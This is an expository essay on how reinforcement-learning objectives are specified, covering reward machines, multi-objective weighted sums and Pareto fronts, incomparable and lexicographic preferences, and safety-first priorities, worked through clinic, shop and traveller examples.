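A reward machine adds memory to a reward in a systematic way. *Reward Machines* (Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues, 2020) defines it as a machine with finitely many states of its own, which moves between them when certain events happen. Its current state determines which reward function applies. In one of the paper's examples, a robot must deliver coffee to an office without breaking any decorations. The machine starts in a state where reaching the office earns nothing. When the robot picks up the coffee, the machine moves to a second state, where reaching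 the office earns 1. If the robot breaks a decoration, the task ends with no reward.

Suppose a shop has a rule against sending a customer marketing emails within seven days of a complaint. It decides each morning whether to email the customer, and complaints arrive later in the day. The machine's state is the number of days left in the quiet period.

| Days left | Reward for emailing | Reward for not emailing | Next day, no complaint | Next day, after a complaint |
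|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 7 |
| 1 to 7 | −10 | 0 | One fewer | 7 |

The machine's eight states let the reward for emailing a given customer differ between the day after a complaint and a year later, which the customer state alone would not allow. The reward depends only on the current pair of customer state and machine state. Toro Icarte and colleagues prove that these pairs form an ordinary MDP, in which every policy earns the same expected discounted reward as it does with the machine.

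The first drawback is that the machine increases the number of states. If the shop distinguishes three levels of customer interest, the machine turns those three states into 24. Planning for several customers at once multiplies the states again, as it did for the repeated advertisements. The shop can avoid this second increase by planning for each customer separately, but only if the customers don't affect one another or compete for the same staff or budget.

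More states also make learning harder, because a simple learning program has to try each action in each combination. Toro Icarte and colleagues reduce the number of trials needed by using each experience several times. When the shop sends an email and sees what the customer does, the program also calculates what the reward and the next count would have been for the other seven counts, so it learns about all eight from one email. The researchers prove that a standard learning method still finds an optimal policy this way, provided it keeps trying every action in every combination. However, the method assumes that customers respond in the same way whatever the count. If people who have just complained react differently to emails, the model of the customer must include the count too.

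Another of their methods splits the task into stages and learns each one separately, which can be fast but may not find the best policy. The coffee robot, for example, learns to go to the nearest coffee machine even when one further away would make the whole trip shorter.

The designer also has to know in advance what to record. Somebody must decide whether a sarcastic reply counts as a complaint, and write a program that detects it. If customers also resent emails after a refused refund, the reward machine can't account for that, because it has no record of refunds. Toro Icarte and colleagues mention that programs can learn reward machines from data or demonstrations. This saves the designer some work, but the data must include cases where the relevant history made a difference.

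Finally, a machine with finitely many states can count only up to a fixed limit. It can't enforce a rule that the shop must never send a customer more emails in total than the customer has sent to the shop, because the difference between the two totals could exceed any such limit. If the shop is willing to stop counting the difference at 50, a finite machine is enough.

### How much history a preference needs

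A designer who adds memory by hand may record too much or too little. Haskell (2026), in *History-Dependent Recursive Preferences in Markov Decision Processes*, derives the memory from the preference itself, for problems with a fixed number of periods. Haskell merges two histories if they meet three conditions:

- they end in the same physical state;
- every plan for the future is equally good after either of them;
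- they still meet these conditions after any further step that is the same for both.

Under certain axioms, the groups that result are the smallest memory from which one can evaluate plans step by step.

The same test works for the email rule. A customer who complained ten days ago belongs in the same group as one who has never complained, since the shop may now treat them alike. But customers who complained three and four days ago belong in different groups, because an email four days from now would break the rule for the first and not for the second. The test produces eight groups, one for each state of the reward machine, so no smaller machine would work.

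Haskell considers preferences that a sum of rewards can't always represent. Tastes can change with experience, so someone used to high consumption may get less satisfaction from the same amount. Attitudes to risk can also depend on the past. Adding the smallest necessary memory of the past to the state therefore doesn't guarantee that a reward function on the enlarged state represents the preference.

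Under further conditions, Haskell separates the memory into one part for beliefs and another for tastes. In the shop's case, a recent complaint might change both how likely the owner thinks the customer is to buy and how much the owner minds bothering them. The likelihood of buying belongs in the transition probabilities, and the owner's reluctance belongs in the reward. A designer who adds "days since complaint" to the state may not notice that it affects both.

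### Other ways to state an objective

One can also replace the Markov reward with another kind of objective instead of enlarging the state. Subramani, Williams and colleagues (2023) compared 17 kinds, including Markov rewards with a fixed discount, in *On the Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning*. One kind can express another if, in every finite environment, it can produce every ranking of policies that the other can. They determined whether the first kind can express the second for all 289 ordered pairs.

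Fourteen of the other 16 kinds are strictly more expressive than Markov rewards. They include reward machines and regularised reinforcement learning, which adds a score for how the policy spreads its choices across the actions in each state. The remaining two, long-run average reward and linear temporal logic, are incomparable with Markov rewards, meaning that each can express some rankings that Markov rewards can't, but not all the rankings that Markov rewards can.

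In linear temporal logic, an objective is a sentence about the whole history, using words like "always", "eventually" and "until". A policy ranks higher the more likely it is to make the sentence true. Suppose a courier sets off each hour with probability p and otherwise waits. The parcel eventually arrives with probability 1 if p is above zero, however small, and never arrives if p is zero. The objective "eventually deliver" therefore ranks all positive p equally, above p = 0. Discounted reward can't reproduce this ranking, because a policy's value changes continuously with p. If every positive p had the same value, p = 0 would have that value too.

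Linear temporal logic, however, cannot express degrees. If three doctors are certain to reach a fair, a good and an excellent diagnosis respectively, a formula is true or false of each, so at least two of them must get the same rating. A Markov reward can rank all three, which makes it better suited to graded purposes.

Subramani and colleagues also compare reward machines, regularised reinforcement learning, linear temporal logic, long-run average reward, and rewards with a further function applied to the expected total. They find that, for any two of these, each can express rankings that the other cannot. Moving from Markov reward to a more expressive objective therefore means choosing which extra rankings to gain.

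These results are limited as practical advice because they cover only policies that ignore history, although reward machines are most useful for agents that remember the past. They also don't consider how hard each objective is to optimise, and some of the proofs depend on unrealistic precision. For example, an objective that applies an arbitrary function to each history's discounted total before averaging is as expressive as any score on whole histories, but the proof chooses rewards so that no two histories have the same total. If γ = 0.1 and each transition has a different digit from 1 to 8 as its reward, a history with rewards 3, 1 and 4 has a total that begins 3.14, and the digits identify the whole history. A computer that stores only 16 digits couldn't distinguish histories that first differ after about 16 transitions.

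Some purposes can't be expressed even by scoring whole histories. Subramani and colleagues give the example of wanting an outcome to have at least a certain probability, with no benefit from exceeding it. Suppose the hospital manager wants patients to have at least a 90% chance of a diagnosis, and three policies offer 80%, 90% and 95%. The manager ranks the 90% and 95% policies equally and the 80% policy below them. If a diagnosis scores higher than no diagnosis, the 95% policy scores higher on average than the 90% policy. If they score the same, all three policies tie. Enlarging the state to record more history doesn't help, because the manager's purpose concerns the probability of a diagnosis, which isn't a property of any single history.

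Subramani and colleagues point out that when an environment has finitely many possible histories, any ranking of this kind must violate continuity or independence. The manager's ranking violates independence. It treats a 95% chance and a 90% chance as equally good because both meet the target, but mixing each evenly with an 86% chance gives 90.5% and 88%, and only 90.5% meets the target.

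## Adding up several aims with weights

A diagnosis should be accurate, quick and cheap, and a doctor often has to give up some of one to get more of another. To model a purpose with several parts, a designer can start from a reward vector, a list with one reward for each aim. A blood test might get 3 for accuracy, −1 for speed and −2 for cost. The usual way to turn the list into a single reward is a weighted sum,

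r(s, a) = w₁r₁(s, a) + w₂r₂(s, a) + … + wₖrₖ(s, a)

where r₁ to rₖ are the rewards for the k aims and w₁ to wₖ are their weights. With weights of 2, 1 and 1, the blood test gets 6 − 1 − 2 = 3. The formula also works for whole policies, because expected discounted reward is itself built from sums. A policy's value is the weighted sum of the values it would have for each aim alone.

The weights act as fixed exchange rates. Here a point of accuracy is worth two points of speed, whether the diagnosis is nearly certain or still a guess.

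People can agree on some comparisons without agreeing on weights. One policy dominates another if it does at least as well on every aim and better on at least one. The Pareto front is the set of available policies that no other available policy dominates. If all the weights are positive, the policy with the highest weighted sum is on the front, since any policy that dominated it would have a higher sum. But the front can also include policies that don't have the highest sum under any choice of weights.

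### A compromise that no weights select

Suppose a clinic can handle a case in three ways, and scores each from 0 to 10 for accuracy and speed. A full work-up scores (10, 0), a guess on the spot scores (0, 10) and a short examination scores (4, 4). None of them dominates another. If accuracy has weight w and speed has weight 1 − w, the weighted sums are

- 10w for the work-up;
- 10(1 − w) for the guess;
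- 4 for the short examination.

When w is ½, the work-up and the guess both score 5. For any other w, one of them scores more than 5. The short examination therefore never scores highest, even if the clinic cares equally about accuracy and speed. The weights needn't add up to 1, since only their ratio matters.

An examination that scored (6, 6) would win whenever w was between 0.4 and 0.6. On a graph of accuracy against speed, (6, 6) lies above the straight line from (10, 0) to (0, 10). Weights can pick out a compromise above that line but not one below it. *Scalar reward is not enough* (Vamplew, Smith and colleagues, 2021) describes policies that weights cannot pick out as lying in concave regions of the Pareto front, and argues that an agent with a scalar reward may therefore miss the policy its user would like best.

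### Tossing a coin

The clinic could also toss a coin for each patient, doing the work-up on heads and guessing on tails. The average scores would be (5, 5), which is better than the short examination on both aims. If the clinic can choose at random, the short examination isn't on the Pareto front, and the weighted sum correctly excluded it.

This is a good reply if the clinic cares only about its averages, but no patient gets (5, 5). Half the patients wait a long time for an accurate diagnosis, and the other half get a quick guess. If a diagnosis is useless when it is late or wrong, the coin toss helps nobody, whereas the short examination helps everyone a little.

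Suppose the clinic's utility for a pair of scores is the lower of the two. The clinic can average each score across its patients and take the lower average, or take the lower score for each patient and average those.

| Policy | Expected scores | Utility of the expected scores | Expected utility of the scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work-up | (10, 0) | 0 | 0 |
| Guess | (0, 10) | 0 | 0 |
| Short examination | (4, 4) | 4 | 4 |
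| Coin toss | (5, 5) | 5 | 0 |

Of the four, the coin toss has the highest utility of expected scores, and the short examination has the highest expected utility. If the utility were a weighted sum, the last two columns would be identical, because averaging weighted sums gives the same result as taking the weighted sum of the averages.

The right column depends on who bears the results. *It's a matter of timescale* (Mertens, Alegre and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a company that edits large numbers of videos every day and cares about its average power use and average delay. Averaging first makes sense for that company. A patient goes through a treatment only once, so the average over other patients matters little to that patient.

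### Scores that build up

The expected-utility column comes from a utility function on histories, so the clinic's preference satisfies the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms. One number per history can therefore represent it, even though no weighted sum can. If every case takes a single visit, a Markov reward is enough. The designer sets the reward for each action to the lower of its two scores, which is 0 for the work-up and the guess and 4 for the short examination.

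This stops working when the scores build up over several visits. Suppose that at each of two visits the doctor can either run tests, which adds 4 for accuracy, or deal with paperwork, which adds 4 for speed. Doing one of each gives (4, 4), with a utility of 4. Doing the same thing twice gives (8, 0) or (0, 8), with a utility of 0. But the lower score at each visit is 0, so adding up the lower scores gives 0 for every plan.

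No other Markov reward works either, unless the state records what the doctor did first. This reverses the problem with the two wards, because the clinic now wants the two choices to differ, but the same equation rules it out. The remedy is again to include the running totals in the state, so that the reward for each visit can be the change in utility, as it was for each delivery of tomatoes. Tests at the first visit earn 0, because the lower total is still 0, and paperwork at the second visit then earns 4.

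Applying the utility separately at every step is sometimes the right choice, as in Mertens and colleagues' example of a car that hits things. Doubling the force of an impact much more than doubles the harm, but a long series of gentle bumps never amounts to a crash. A nonlinear utility applied to each step's reward represents this harm correctly, so there is no need to track the totals.

### Several time scales at once

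Mertens and colleagues argue that a single problem can need all three treatments. In their example, an employer assigns three workers to three tasks involving toxic substances, every day for 30 days. A worker's dose depends on the task and on the worker's skill. These are the daily doses before some random variation:

| Worker | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most skilled | 17.5 | 6.25 | 2.5 |
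| Middle | 28 | 10 | 4 |
| Least skilled | 56 | 20 | 8 |

A worker's utility falls steeply once the dose passes about 25 in a day or about 400 in a month. If the most skilled worker always does task 1, the middle one task 2 and the least skilled task 3, everyone is normally safe each day, but the most skilled worker gets 30 × 17.5 = 525 over the month. Rotating the workers spreads the monthly dose, but the middle worker exceeds the daily limit whenever they do task 1.

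Mertens and colleagues trained programs to plan for the separate time scales. The program that planned only for single days mostly kept people on the tasks that suited their skill. The one that maximised the expected utility of each month's doses switched people between tasks, so everyone ended up near 400 but some occasionally exceeded the daily limit. The one that maximised the utility of the average doses rotated the two more skilled workers and gave the least skilled one far too high a dose. A fourth program, which multiplied the three kinds of utility together, gave the least skilled worker the worst task even more often.

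The experiment is weak evidence about the best schedules, since each objective had a different learning method and only three runs. However, arithmetic supports the researchers' conclusion that the employer can't keep everyone safe. The most skilled worker absorbs 25% of a task's toxicity, so that worker can do tasks with a total toxicity of 1,600 before reaching the limit of 400. The others absorb 40% and 80%, so their totals are 1,000 and 500. Together the workers can handle 3,100, but the three tasks have toxicities of 70, 25 and 10, which add up to 3,150 over 30 days.

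The utility functions also explain why a program might sacrifice one worker. Each worker contributes a score between 0 and 1, and the program adds the three scores with equal weights. Overexposing one worker lowers the total by at most 1, however large the dose, so the program can sometimes get a higher total by doing so to protect the other two. Each worker's utility is non-linear in the dose, but the total is still a weighted sum of those utilities.

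### When a single Markov reward exists

The lower-score utility is only one way to combine aims. In *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, Skalse and Abate (2024) consider all objectives that rank policies by their expected discounted totals for each aim. They prove that, with the states, actions, transition probabilities, starting conditions and discount factor held fixed, if any Markov reward ranks all the policies as such an objective does, then some weighted sum of the original rewards does too. A single Markov reward can therefore represent such an objective exactly when a weighted sum with fixed weights can.

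The coin toss shows why. The clinic ranks the work-up and the guess equally by the utility of their expected scores, so a Markov reward would have to give both the same value. The coin toss between them would then have that value too, because its value is the average of theirs. But the clinic ranks the coin toss above both.

Skalse and Abate compare their theorem to one about groups of people that the economist John Harsanyi proved in 1955. Harsanyi assumed that every person has a von Neumann–Morgenstern utility function, that the group has one too, and that the group is indifferent between two lotteries whenever every member is. The group's utility must then be a weighted sum of its members' utilities. Aims take the place of people in the reinforcement learning version. This version needed a new proof because a process can have infinitely many histories, and because an agent's policies can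 produce only some of the lotteries over those histories.

Objectives that fail the test include maximising the lowest-scoring aim, counting how many aims reach a target, strict priorities, and constraints. The exceptions are trivial. For example, maximising the lowest-scoring aim reduces to a single reward if the same aim scores lowest under every policy, since the others then never matter.

Skalse and Abate explain the result by saying that the best action may depend on how much of each reward the agent has already collected. That explanation fits expected utility better than the objectives in their theorem. When only the expected totals count, the agent may do best by choosing at random in fixed proportions, without remembering anything, as the clinic does with its coin.

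The theorem concerns reproducing the whole ranking of policies, which is a demanding standard. If the clinic only wanted the short examination to come out best, it could give a reward of 1 for that and 0 for anything else. Skalse and Abate reply that in complex environments a learning program rarely finds the best policy, so the reward must also rank the imperfect ones correctly. The clinic would also need to know the best compromise before it could write such a reward, and finding that compromise was the point of scoring accuracy and speed.

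Enlarging the state helps with expected utility, as it did with the two visits, but not with the utility of the expected scores. This is because the clinic prefers the coin toss to either of two options it ranks equally, which violates independence.

Skalse and Abate also show that if γ is at least 0.5, two Markov rewards that rank every conceivable history alike have totals that differ only in scale and by a constant. A designer therefore can't make an agent cautious about risk by finding a Markov reward whose totals are a curved function of the old ones. They also consider tasks about what the agent could do, such as always being able to return to the start. If the environment is known, some ordinary reward works for such a task, but no single reward works in every environment unless the task doesn't really depend on the environment.

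### The traveller

Tschantz, Datta and Wing found limits of weighted sums in an example about travel expenses. A man in Philadelphia has a business meeting in New York and an invitation to lecture at a conference in Washington, which will pay for his travel. He doesn't have time to drive to both, so he can attend both only if he flies to each. Driving to an event scores 2 for that event's purpose, flying scores 1 because it costs more, and not going scores 0.

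| Plan | Business | Lecture |
|---|---|---|
| Drive to New York only | 2 | 0 |
| Drive to Washington only | 0 | 2 |
| Fly to both | 1 | 1 |

The traveller flies to both. A weighted average, which Tschantz and colleagues describe as the traditional way to combine purposes, can't explain this choice. If business has weight a and the lecture has weight b, driving for business scores 2a, driving to the lecture scores 2b, and flying to both scores a + b. The last score is halfway between the other two, so it can't be higher than both. With equal weights the three plans tie, and with any other weights driving to the more important event scores highest. Discounting breaks the tie against flying, because the second flight counts for less.

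Tschantz and colleagues could have repaired the example and kept the weighted average by changing one number. If flying scored 1.5, then before discounting the traveller should fly to both events unless one mattered more than three times as much as the other. But their second objection to the weighted average would still apply.

### Which purpose an action served

In the story, auditors from both events question the flights. The conference's auditor says the flight to Washington wasn't for the lecture, because the man would have driven if he hadn't had the meeting. The employer is even less willing to pay for that flight, since he didn't need to go to Washington to reach New York.

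Suppose flying does score 1.5 and both purposes have a weight of ½. Each flight then has a combined reward of 0.75, and you can't tell from this number which event the flight was for. Tschantz and colleagues consider recovering this information with a counterfactual test. Under this test, a flight was for the lecture if the traveller would not have taken it while planning for business alone, and vice versa.

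Under the test, the flight to Washington was for the lecture, because if he had cared only about business, he would have driven to New York and never gone to Washington. It was also for business, because if he had cared only about the lecture, he would have driven to Washington instead of flying. By the same reasoning, the flight to New York was for both purposes. The conference would then have grounds to pay for that flight, which Tschantz and colleagues find counterintuitive.

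Tschantz and colleagues have a better answer for people who consider one purpose at a time. Suppose Yahoo!, which has promised not to contact children for marketing, renames its games site because the new name is easier to market. It then writes to all users, including children, so they can update their bookmarks. Tschantz and colleagues say the letters are for customer service, because by then the company has settled on the name and is no longer thinking about marketing. This approach follows the philosopher Michael Bratman, who described planning as a series of steps in which earlier decisions limit later ones.

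But the traveller can't have planned this way. If he had thought about New York first, he would have decided to drive there and turned down the lecture. Tschantz and colleagues suggest that he flew to Washington for the lecture, under the constraint that the trip must not make him miss the meeting. Most people would describe the flight this way, but this explanation no longer uses a weighted sum.

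Keeping the rewards separate recovers part of what the sum loses. The flight to Washington scores (0, 1.5), so it contributed only to the lecture, and the conference can pay for only that flight. But the vector doesn't show why the man flew instead of driving, because that depended on both events.

The weights can also be hard to recover from behaviour. Suppose the doctor with a private practice gives treatment a weight of 1 and profit a weight of w. When the X-ray is clear, an immediate diagnosis is worth 12, and a referral followed by a diagnosis is worth 10.8 + 9w. The doctor will refer every patient if w is above 2/15, or about 0.13, and only the unclear cases if it is below. An auditor with a complete log could tell whether w was above or below 2/15. But if the doctor referred only the unclear cases, the auditor could not tell whether the doctor cared slightly about profit or not at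 all.

In *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning*, Shah, Lisowska and colleagues (2026) estimate weights from the behaviour of several people at once. In their test, simulated travellers crossed a grid where water was forbidden, and some preferred grass while others preferred rocks. From 20 unlabelled routes, the program separated the two groups, estimated weights for each and identified water as forbidden. But it also marked some ordinary squares as forbidden, only because nobody had crossed them. Shah and colleagues acknowledge that even a reward of zero everywhere can explain the same behaviour.

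### Silver and Vamplew on scalar reward

Vamplew, Foale and Dazeley report in *Scalar reward is not enough for aligned AGI* that Richard Sutton said "there is no such thing as a multiobjective problem" after a 2015 talk on problems with several objectives. *Reward is enough* (Silver, Singh and colleagues, 2021), which Sutton co-wrote, takes the milder position that a scalar reward can represent weighted combinations of objectives, different trade-offs over time, and attitudes to risk.

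Vamplew and colleagues accept that a scalar can represent weighted combinations, but reply that these are not enough, for the reason the short examination illustrates. Silver and colleagues' formal model allows an answer that they don't spell out. In the model, both the agent's action and what the environment returns can depend on the entire history, so a reward can use the running totals and the short examination can rank first. The reward can reflect attitudes to risk in the same way, so Skalse and Abate's result about Markov rewards doesn't apply.

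Vamplew and colleagues list the drawbacks of doing this, using the example of maximising one aim once another has reached a threshold. The second aim's total may pass the threshold and later fall below it, so they say the agent must get zero reward until the task ends, which slows learning. The state must also include the totals, and they ask why an agent with that information shouldn't use it directly. Finally, an agent whose reward is already combined into a single number can maximise the expected utility of the totals but not the utility of the expected totals.

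The delay is avoidable, at least without discounting, because the reward at each step can be the change in utility, which is negative if the total falls. The larger state is a drawback, but it isn't a reason to prefer vectors, since Mertens and colleagues also had to add the totals to the state in their multi-objective problem. The last point is the strongest, because if a company cares about the utility of its averages, no reward given during individual histories can express that.

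Each side also believes its problem is the more general one. Silver and colleagues treat multi-objective learning as a special case of maximising reward, and argue that a solution to the general problem will solve it too. Vamplew and colleagues answer that a single reward is just a vector of length one, so methods for vectors also work for scalars but not the other way round. This is correct as a point about notation, but an agent with a vector still has to choose, and in the approach Vamplew and colleagues recommend, it does so with a utility function that turns the vector into a number. The disagreement is therefore partly about whether that conversion happens before the agent receives the reward or inside the agent.

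They also disagree about animals. Silver and colleagues suggest that one can understand a squirrel as maximising a single reward, such as the absence of hunger, with perception, memory and planning all serving that end. Vamplew and colleagues object that evolution may have had one objective, reproduction, but it produced animals with many separate drives. They point out that animals value food more when hungry and water more when thirsty, so there is no fixed exchange rate between the two. This is good evidence against fixed weights, but not against scalar rewards, because r(s, a) can depend on how hungry the animal is. They also observe that pain needs an immediate response while hunger can wait for hours. This is harder to reconcile with a single reward, since it suggests different discount factors for different aims.

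Silver and colleagues also think intelligence could emerge from almost any reward, even one point for each round pebble collected, if the environment is rich enough. Vamplew and colleagues compare this to the thought experiment in which a superintelligent machine uses up the world's resources to make paperclips. They recommend adding objectives for safety and ethics. But a designer could also add a penalty for harm to a weighted sum, so some of the benefit comes from including the extra aims, not from keeping them separate.

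### Changing the weights later

Keeping the vector helps most clearly when priorities change. Suppose the clinic trains a program with equal weights for accuracy and speed, and the short examination scores (6, 6). An epidemic then makes speed four times as important as accuracy.

| Policy | Scores | Value with weights ½ and ½ | Value with weights 0.2 and 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work-up | (10, 0) | 5 | 2 |
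| Guess | (0, 10) | 5 | 8 |
| Short examination | (6, 6) | 6 | 6 |

A program that has stored the vectors can calculate the last column and switch to guessing immediately. A program that has received only the combined reward has only the values 5, 5 and 6. These don't distinguish the work-up from the guess, so it has to learn again from the new rewards. Vamplew and colleagues accept that it could keep what it has learned about transition probabilities, but it would still act badly until it had received enough of the new rewards. They think this matters because people's values can change quickly, and give public health and animal rights as examples.

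A program that keeps the vector must also learn about policies that are not the best under the present weights, or it will have nothing to switch to when the weights change. Vamplew and colleagues say that multi-objective learning generally takes more computation, increasingly so as the number of objectives grows. At the time of their post, it made up less than 1% of reinforcement learning research, so its methods were also less refined.

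Someone also has to specify the vector of rewards. Vamplew and colleagues think that people find it easier to specify several rewards than one number that covers everything. *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems* (Drago, Mussi and colleagues, 2026) proposes learning the rewards by asking people to compare whole histories, and allows them to answer "incomparable". The method assumes that the designer already knows how many aims there are.

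A vector also makes decisions easier to explain. An agent with a scalar reward can report only that its action had the highest expected total. With separate totals, a robot could explain that going left took a few seconds longer but halved the chance of hitting someone. Vamplew and colleagues propose that people regularly review such trade-offs and adjust the utility function when they disagree with one. An agent could also recognise a trade-off it has never faced. If a parrot gets loose in an automated factory, the system might detect that it has never had to weigh an animal's safety against production, and shut down or ask a person what to do.

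A designer could get some of this by training an agent on the weighted sum while recording each reward separately. An auditor could then see how much a referral contributed to treatment and how much to profit. But to explain why the agent chose the referral, the auditor would also need the total treatment and profit rewards the agent expected from each alternative, and an agent trained only on the sum doesn't estimate these separately.

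## Incomparable outcomes, strict priorities and constraints

A weighted sum lets a gain in one aim make up for a loss in another at a fixed rate. A more complicated utility function lets the rate vary, but it still places every outcome on one scale. Some people can't or won't place outcomes that way. A student may be unable to say which of two careers is better, and a surgeon may refuse any added risk of killing a patient, however much time it would save. A manager may want average costs to stay under a limit and not care how far under.

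### A slightly better offer

Suppose a student compares a career as a corporate lawyer with one as a philosopher, and judges that neither is better. If the two were equally good, any improvement to the legal career would make it the better one. But adding $1,000 to the lawyer's salary doesn't seem to do that. So neither career is better than the other, and they aren't equally good either.

Ruth Chang (2002), in *The Possibility of Parity*, calls this the small-improvement argument and credits it to Ronald de Sousa. One objection is that one career is better, or they are equal, and the student just doesn't know which. Chang answers with a different case. You taste a cup of coffee and a cup of tea and judge that neither tastes better to you. You then find that a slightly more fragrant tea tastes better than the first tea, but not better than the coffee. Ignorance is a less plausible explanation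 here, because you have tasted all three and nobody knows better than you what you like.

People have less authority over which career is better, so Chang adds a version that doesn't rely on judging any particular pair. Suppose the legal career's salary starts so low that the career is clearly worse, then rises until it is clearly better. If one extra dollar can never take the career straight from worse to better, there must be a salary at which it is neither. It can't be equally good at that salary, because then 50 cents less would make it worse and 50 cents more would make it better, so a one-dollar raise would take it from worse to better. This argument resembles the puzzle about how many hairs a man must lose to be bald, and Chang has to argue separately that it doesn't depend on the vagueness of "better", so the coffee and tea example is safer.

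### Parity

Many philosophers who accept the argument conclude that the two careers are incomparable. Chang thinks they may instead be "on a par", a fourth relation alongside better, worse and equally good. Suppose that Mozart and Michelangelo weren't equally creative, and that neither was more creative than the other. Imagine a long line of sculptors that begins with Michelangelo, each slightly worse than the last in a single respect, and ends with a very bad one whom Chang calls Talentlessi. Mozart was clearly more creative than Talentlessi, so those two are comparable. Chang holds that such a small change can't turn a comparable pair into an incomparable one. If she is right, Mozart is comparable with every sculptor in the line, including Michelangelo.

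Completeness fails whether the careers are on a par or incomparable, since neither is at least as good as the other. Chang argues that the fault lies with standard decision theory and not the student, because the theory mistakenly assumes that one must either prefer one of two options or be indifferent between them.

### Utility without completeness

The economist Robert Aumann had already shown how much of utility theory holds without completeness. *Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom* (Aumann, 1962) calls completeness "perhaps the most questionable" of the axioms, even as a standard for how people ought to choose. In Aumann's theory, a preferred option still gets a higher utility, but one option can have a higher utility than another without being preferred to it. One of the theorems was false as stated, and Aumann corrected it in 1964 by either strengthening the continuity assumption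 or requiring that finitely many linear functions define the preference.

Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok (2001), in *Expected Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom*, represent an incomplete preference with a set of utility functions. One option is at least as good as another if every function in the set ranks it at least as high. For example, suppose the student scores law 8 for pay and 2 for interest, and philosophy 2 for pay and 8 for interest. A raise then lifts law's pay score to 8.1. The student thinks pay deserves a weight between 0.4 and 0.6 but can't be more exact.

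| Career | Pay weighted 0.4 | Pay weighted 0.5 | Pay weighted 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Law | 4.4 | 5 | 5.6 |
| Law with the raise | 4.44 | 5.05 | 5.66 |
| Philosophy | 5.6 | 5 | 4.4 |

Law with the raise beats law without it in every column, but neither version beats or loses to philosophy in every column. This is the pattern in the small-improvement argument.

A scalar reward has to use a single column. This does no harm if the student only needs a decision, because the best option in any column is never worse than another available option. It matters more when an auditor judges doctors' choices between two treatments that compare in the same way as the two careers. If the auditor uses the middle column, a doctor may choose either treatment. But if one treatment improves very slightly, any doctor who still chooses the other fails the audit.

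### Having to choose

Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan (2024), in *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning*, name the reward hypothesis as the third dogma. They ask how anyone could measure a walk on the beach and a breakfast on the same scale, and conclude that a reward function can encode only purposes for which all outcomes are comparable. Given this limit of scalar rewards, they ask researchers to know what the axioms commit them to and to stay open to other ways of describing goals, but not to give rewards up. Ghasemi and Crowley (2025), in *Toward Virtuous Reinforcement Learning*, make a similar complaint about ethics. Different moral aims usually have no common numerical scale, so a combined reward depends on the units the designer happened to pick.

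One reply is that an agent has to do something. The student will take up one career or the other, and a program that runs a clinic will treat each patient in some way. In a 1960s survey of utility theory, Fishburn mentions behavioural scientists who insisted that only choices reveal preferences, though he didn't adopt their view. If they are right, a student who picks philosophy has ranked it at least as high as law, and completeness holds automatically.

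But a choice doesn't show that the chooser ranked the options. The student may have tossed a coin, and might have tossed it again if the law firm had offered another $1,000. Someone indifferent between the options would have taken the extra money without tossing. Chang is also referring to judgements people make when they don't have to choose.

Leaving options unranked carries a risk. A student who holds the better law offer might swap it for philosophy, then swap philosophy for the original law offer, and end up $1,000 poorer without making a swap that seemed bad. The student can avoid this by never accepting anything worse than an option already given up, but then the choice depends on which options came earlier.

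### Safety before speed

The surgeon who puts safety strictly first can rank every option. The surgeon prefers a quick, safe operation to a slow, safe one, and prefers both to a fatal error. But a quick operation with any chance of a fatal error ranks below the slow, safe one. This violates continuity, which requires some probability of error at which the two are equally good.

In 1954, Melvin Hausner worked out how to represent preferences without assuming continuity. As Shakerinava and colleagues state his theorem, a preference relation over lotteries satisfies completeness, transitivity and independence if and only if a list of utilities represents it. To compare two lotteries, one averages each utility over each lottery's outcomes and compares the resulting lists lexicographically. The lottery with the higher first average is preferred, and each later average matters only if all the earlier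 ones are equal.

Blume, Brandenburger and Dekel (1989), in *An Overview of Lexicographic Choice Under Uncertainty*, explain that n outcomes never require a list of more than n − 1 utilities. With three outcomes, the lotteries form a triangle. The first utility divides it into parallel lines of tied lotteries, and the second orders the lotteries along each line, so no ties remain for a third to break. With infinitely many outcomes, the list may have to be infinitely long. There are infinitely many histories, because they can have any length, so Hausner's theorem alone doesn't guarantee a short list.

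Shakerinava and colleagues get a list of exactly two numbers by adding an axiom they call Safety First. It singles out one disastrous outcome, written †. For any lotteries P and Q over safe outcomes, and any probability ε above zero,

ε† + (1 − ε)P ≺ Q

where ≺ means "is worse than". They keep continuity for lotteries over safe outcomes. A safe outcome o then has the utility (0, u(o)) and the disaster has (−1, 0), so the first number for any lottery is minus the chance of disaster. For example, a 1% chance of disaster and otherwise an outcome worth 8 gives (−0.01, 7.92). This loses to a safe outcome worth 1, which gives (0, 1).

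Economists had used similar rules before. Blume and colleagues describe one from John Chipman, in which an investor first minimises the chance of ruin and then maximises expected wealth. Shakerinava and colleagues extend the idea to sequences of events by assuming memorylessness. Suppose a step that isn't itself final earns r, and what follows has the utilities (u₁, u₂). Together they have the utilities

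(u₁, (1 + u₁)r + γu₂)

The factor 1 + u₁ is the chance that no disaster follows, so a later disaster cancels rewards the agent has already earned. For example, a step earns 5, γ is 0.9, and the future has a 10% chance of disaster and is otherwise worth 8. The future's utilities are then (−0.1, 7.2), and the total is (−0.1, 0.9 × 5 + 0.9 × 7.2), or (−0.1, 10.98), where the first 0.9 is 1 + u₁ and the second is γ.

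They also prove that a lexicographic MDP with finitely many states and actions has a policy that never chooses at random and is best from every starting state. Ordinary MDPs have the same property, so the property doesn't depend on continuity. But the proof assumes that every number in the list shrinks with delay. In the safety-first model the first number doesn't shrink, because a death next year is as bad as a death today, so the theorem as stated doesn't cover that model. Colaço Carr and colleagues' result covers it for tasks with a fixed number of steps.

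### One penalty for every clinic

Shakerinava and colleagues count the failure of continuity against scalar rewards. In a single finite MDP, however, a large enough penalty for a fatal error produces the same behaviour as a strict priority on safety. There are finitely many policies that always take the same action in a given state, so among them there is a smallest nonzero difference in risk and a largest difference in speed. If the penalty is greater than the largest difference in speed divided by the smallest difference in risk, the safest policies rank first and speed only breaks ties. Shakerinava and colleagues accept that a scalar may be enough when the environment is known and fixed.

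Problems arise when the same reward has to work in other settings. Suppose each minute saved earns a reward of 1, and in each of two clinics a surgeon can save ten minutes by skipping a check.

| Clinic | Added chance of a fatal error | Penalty needed to keep the check |
|---|---|---|
| First | 1 in 1,000 | More than 10,000 |
| Second | 1 in 100,000 | More than 1,000,000 |

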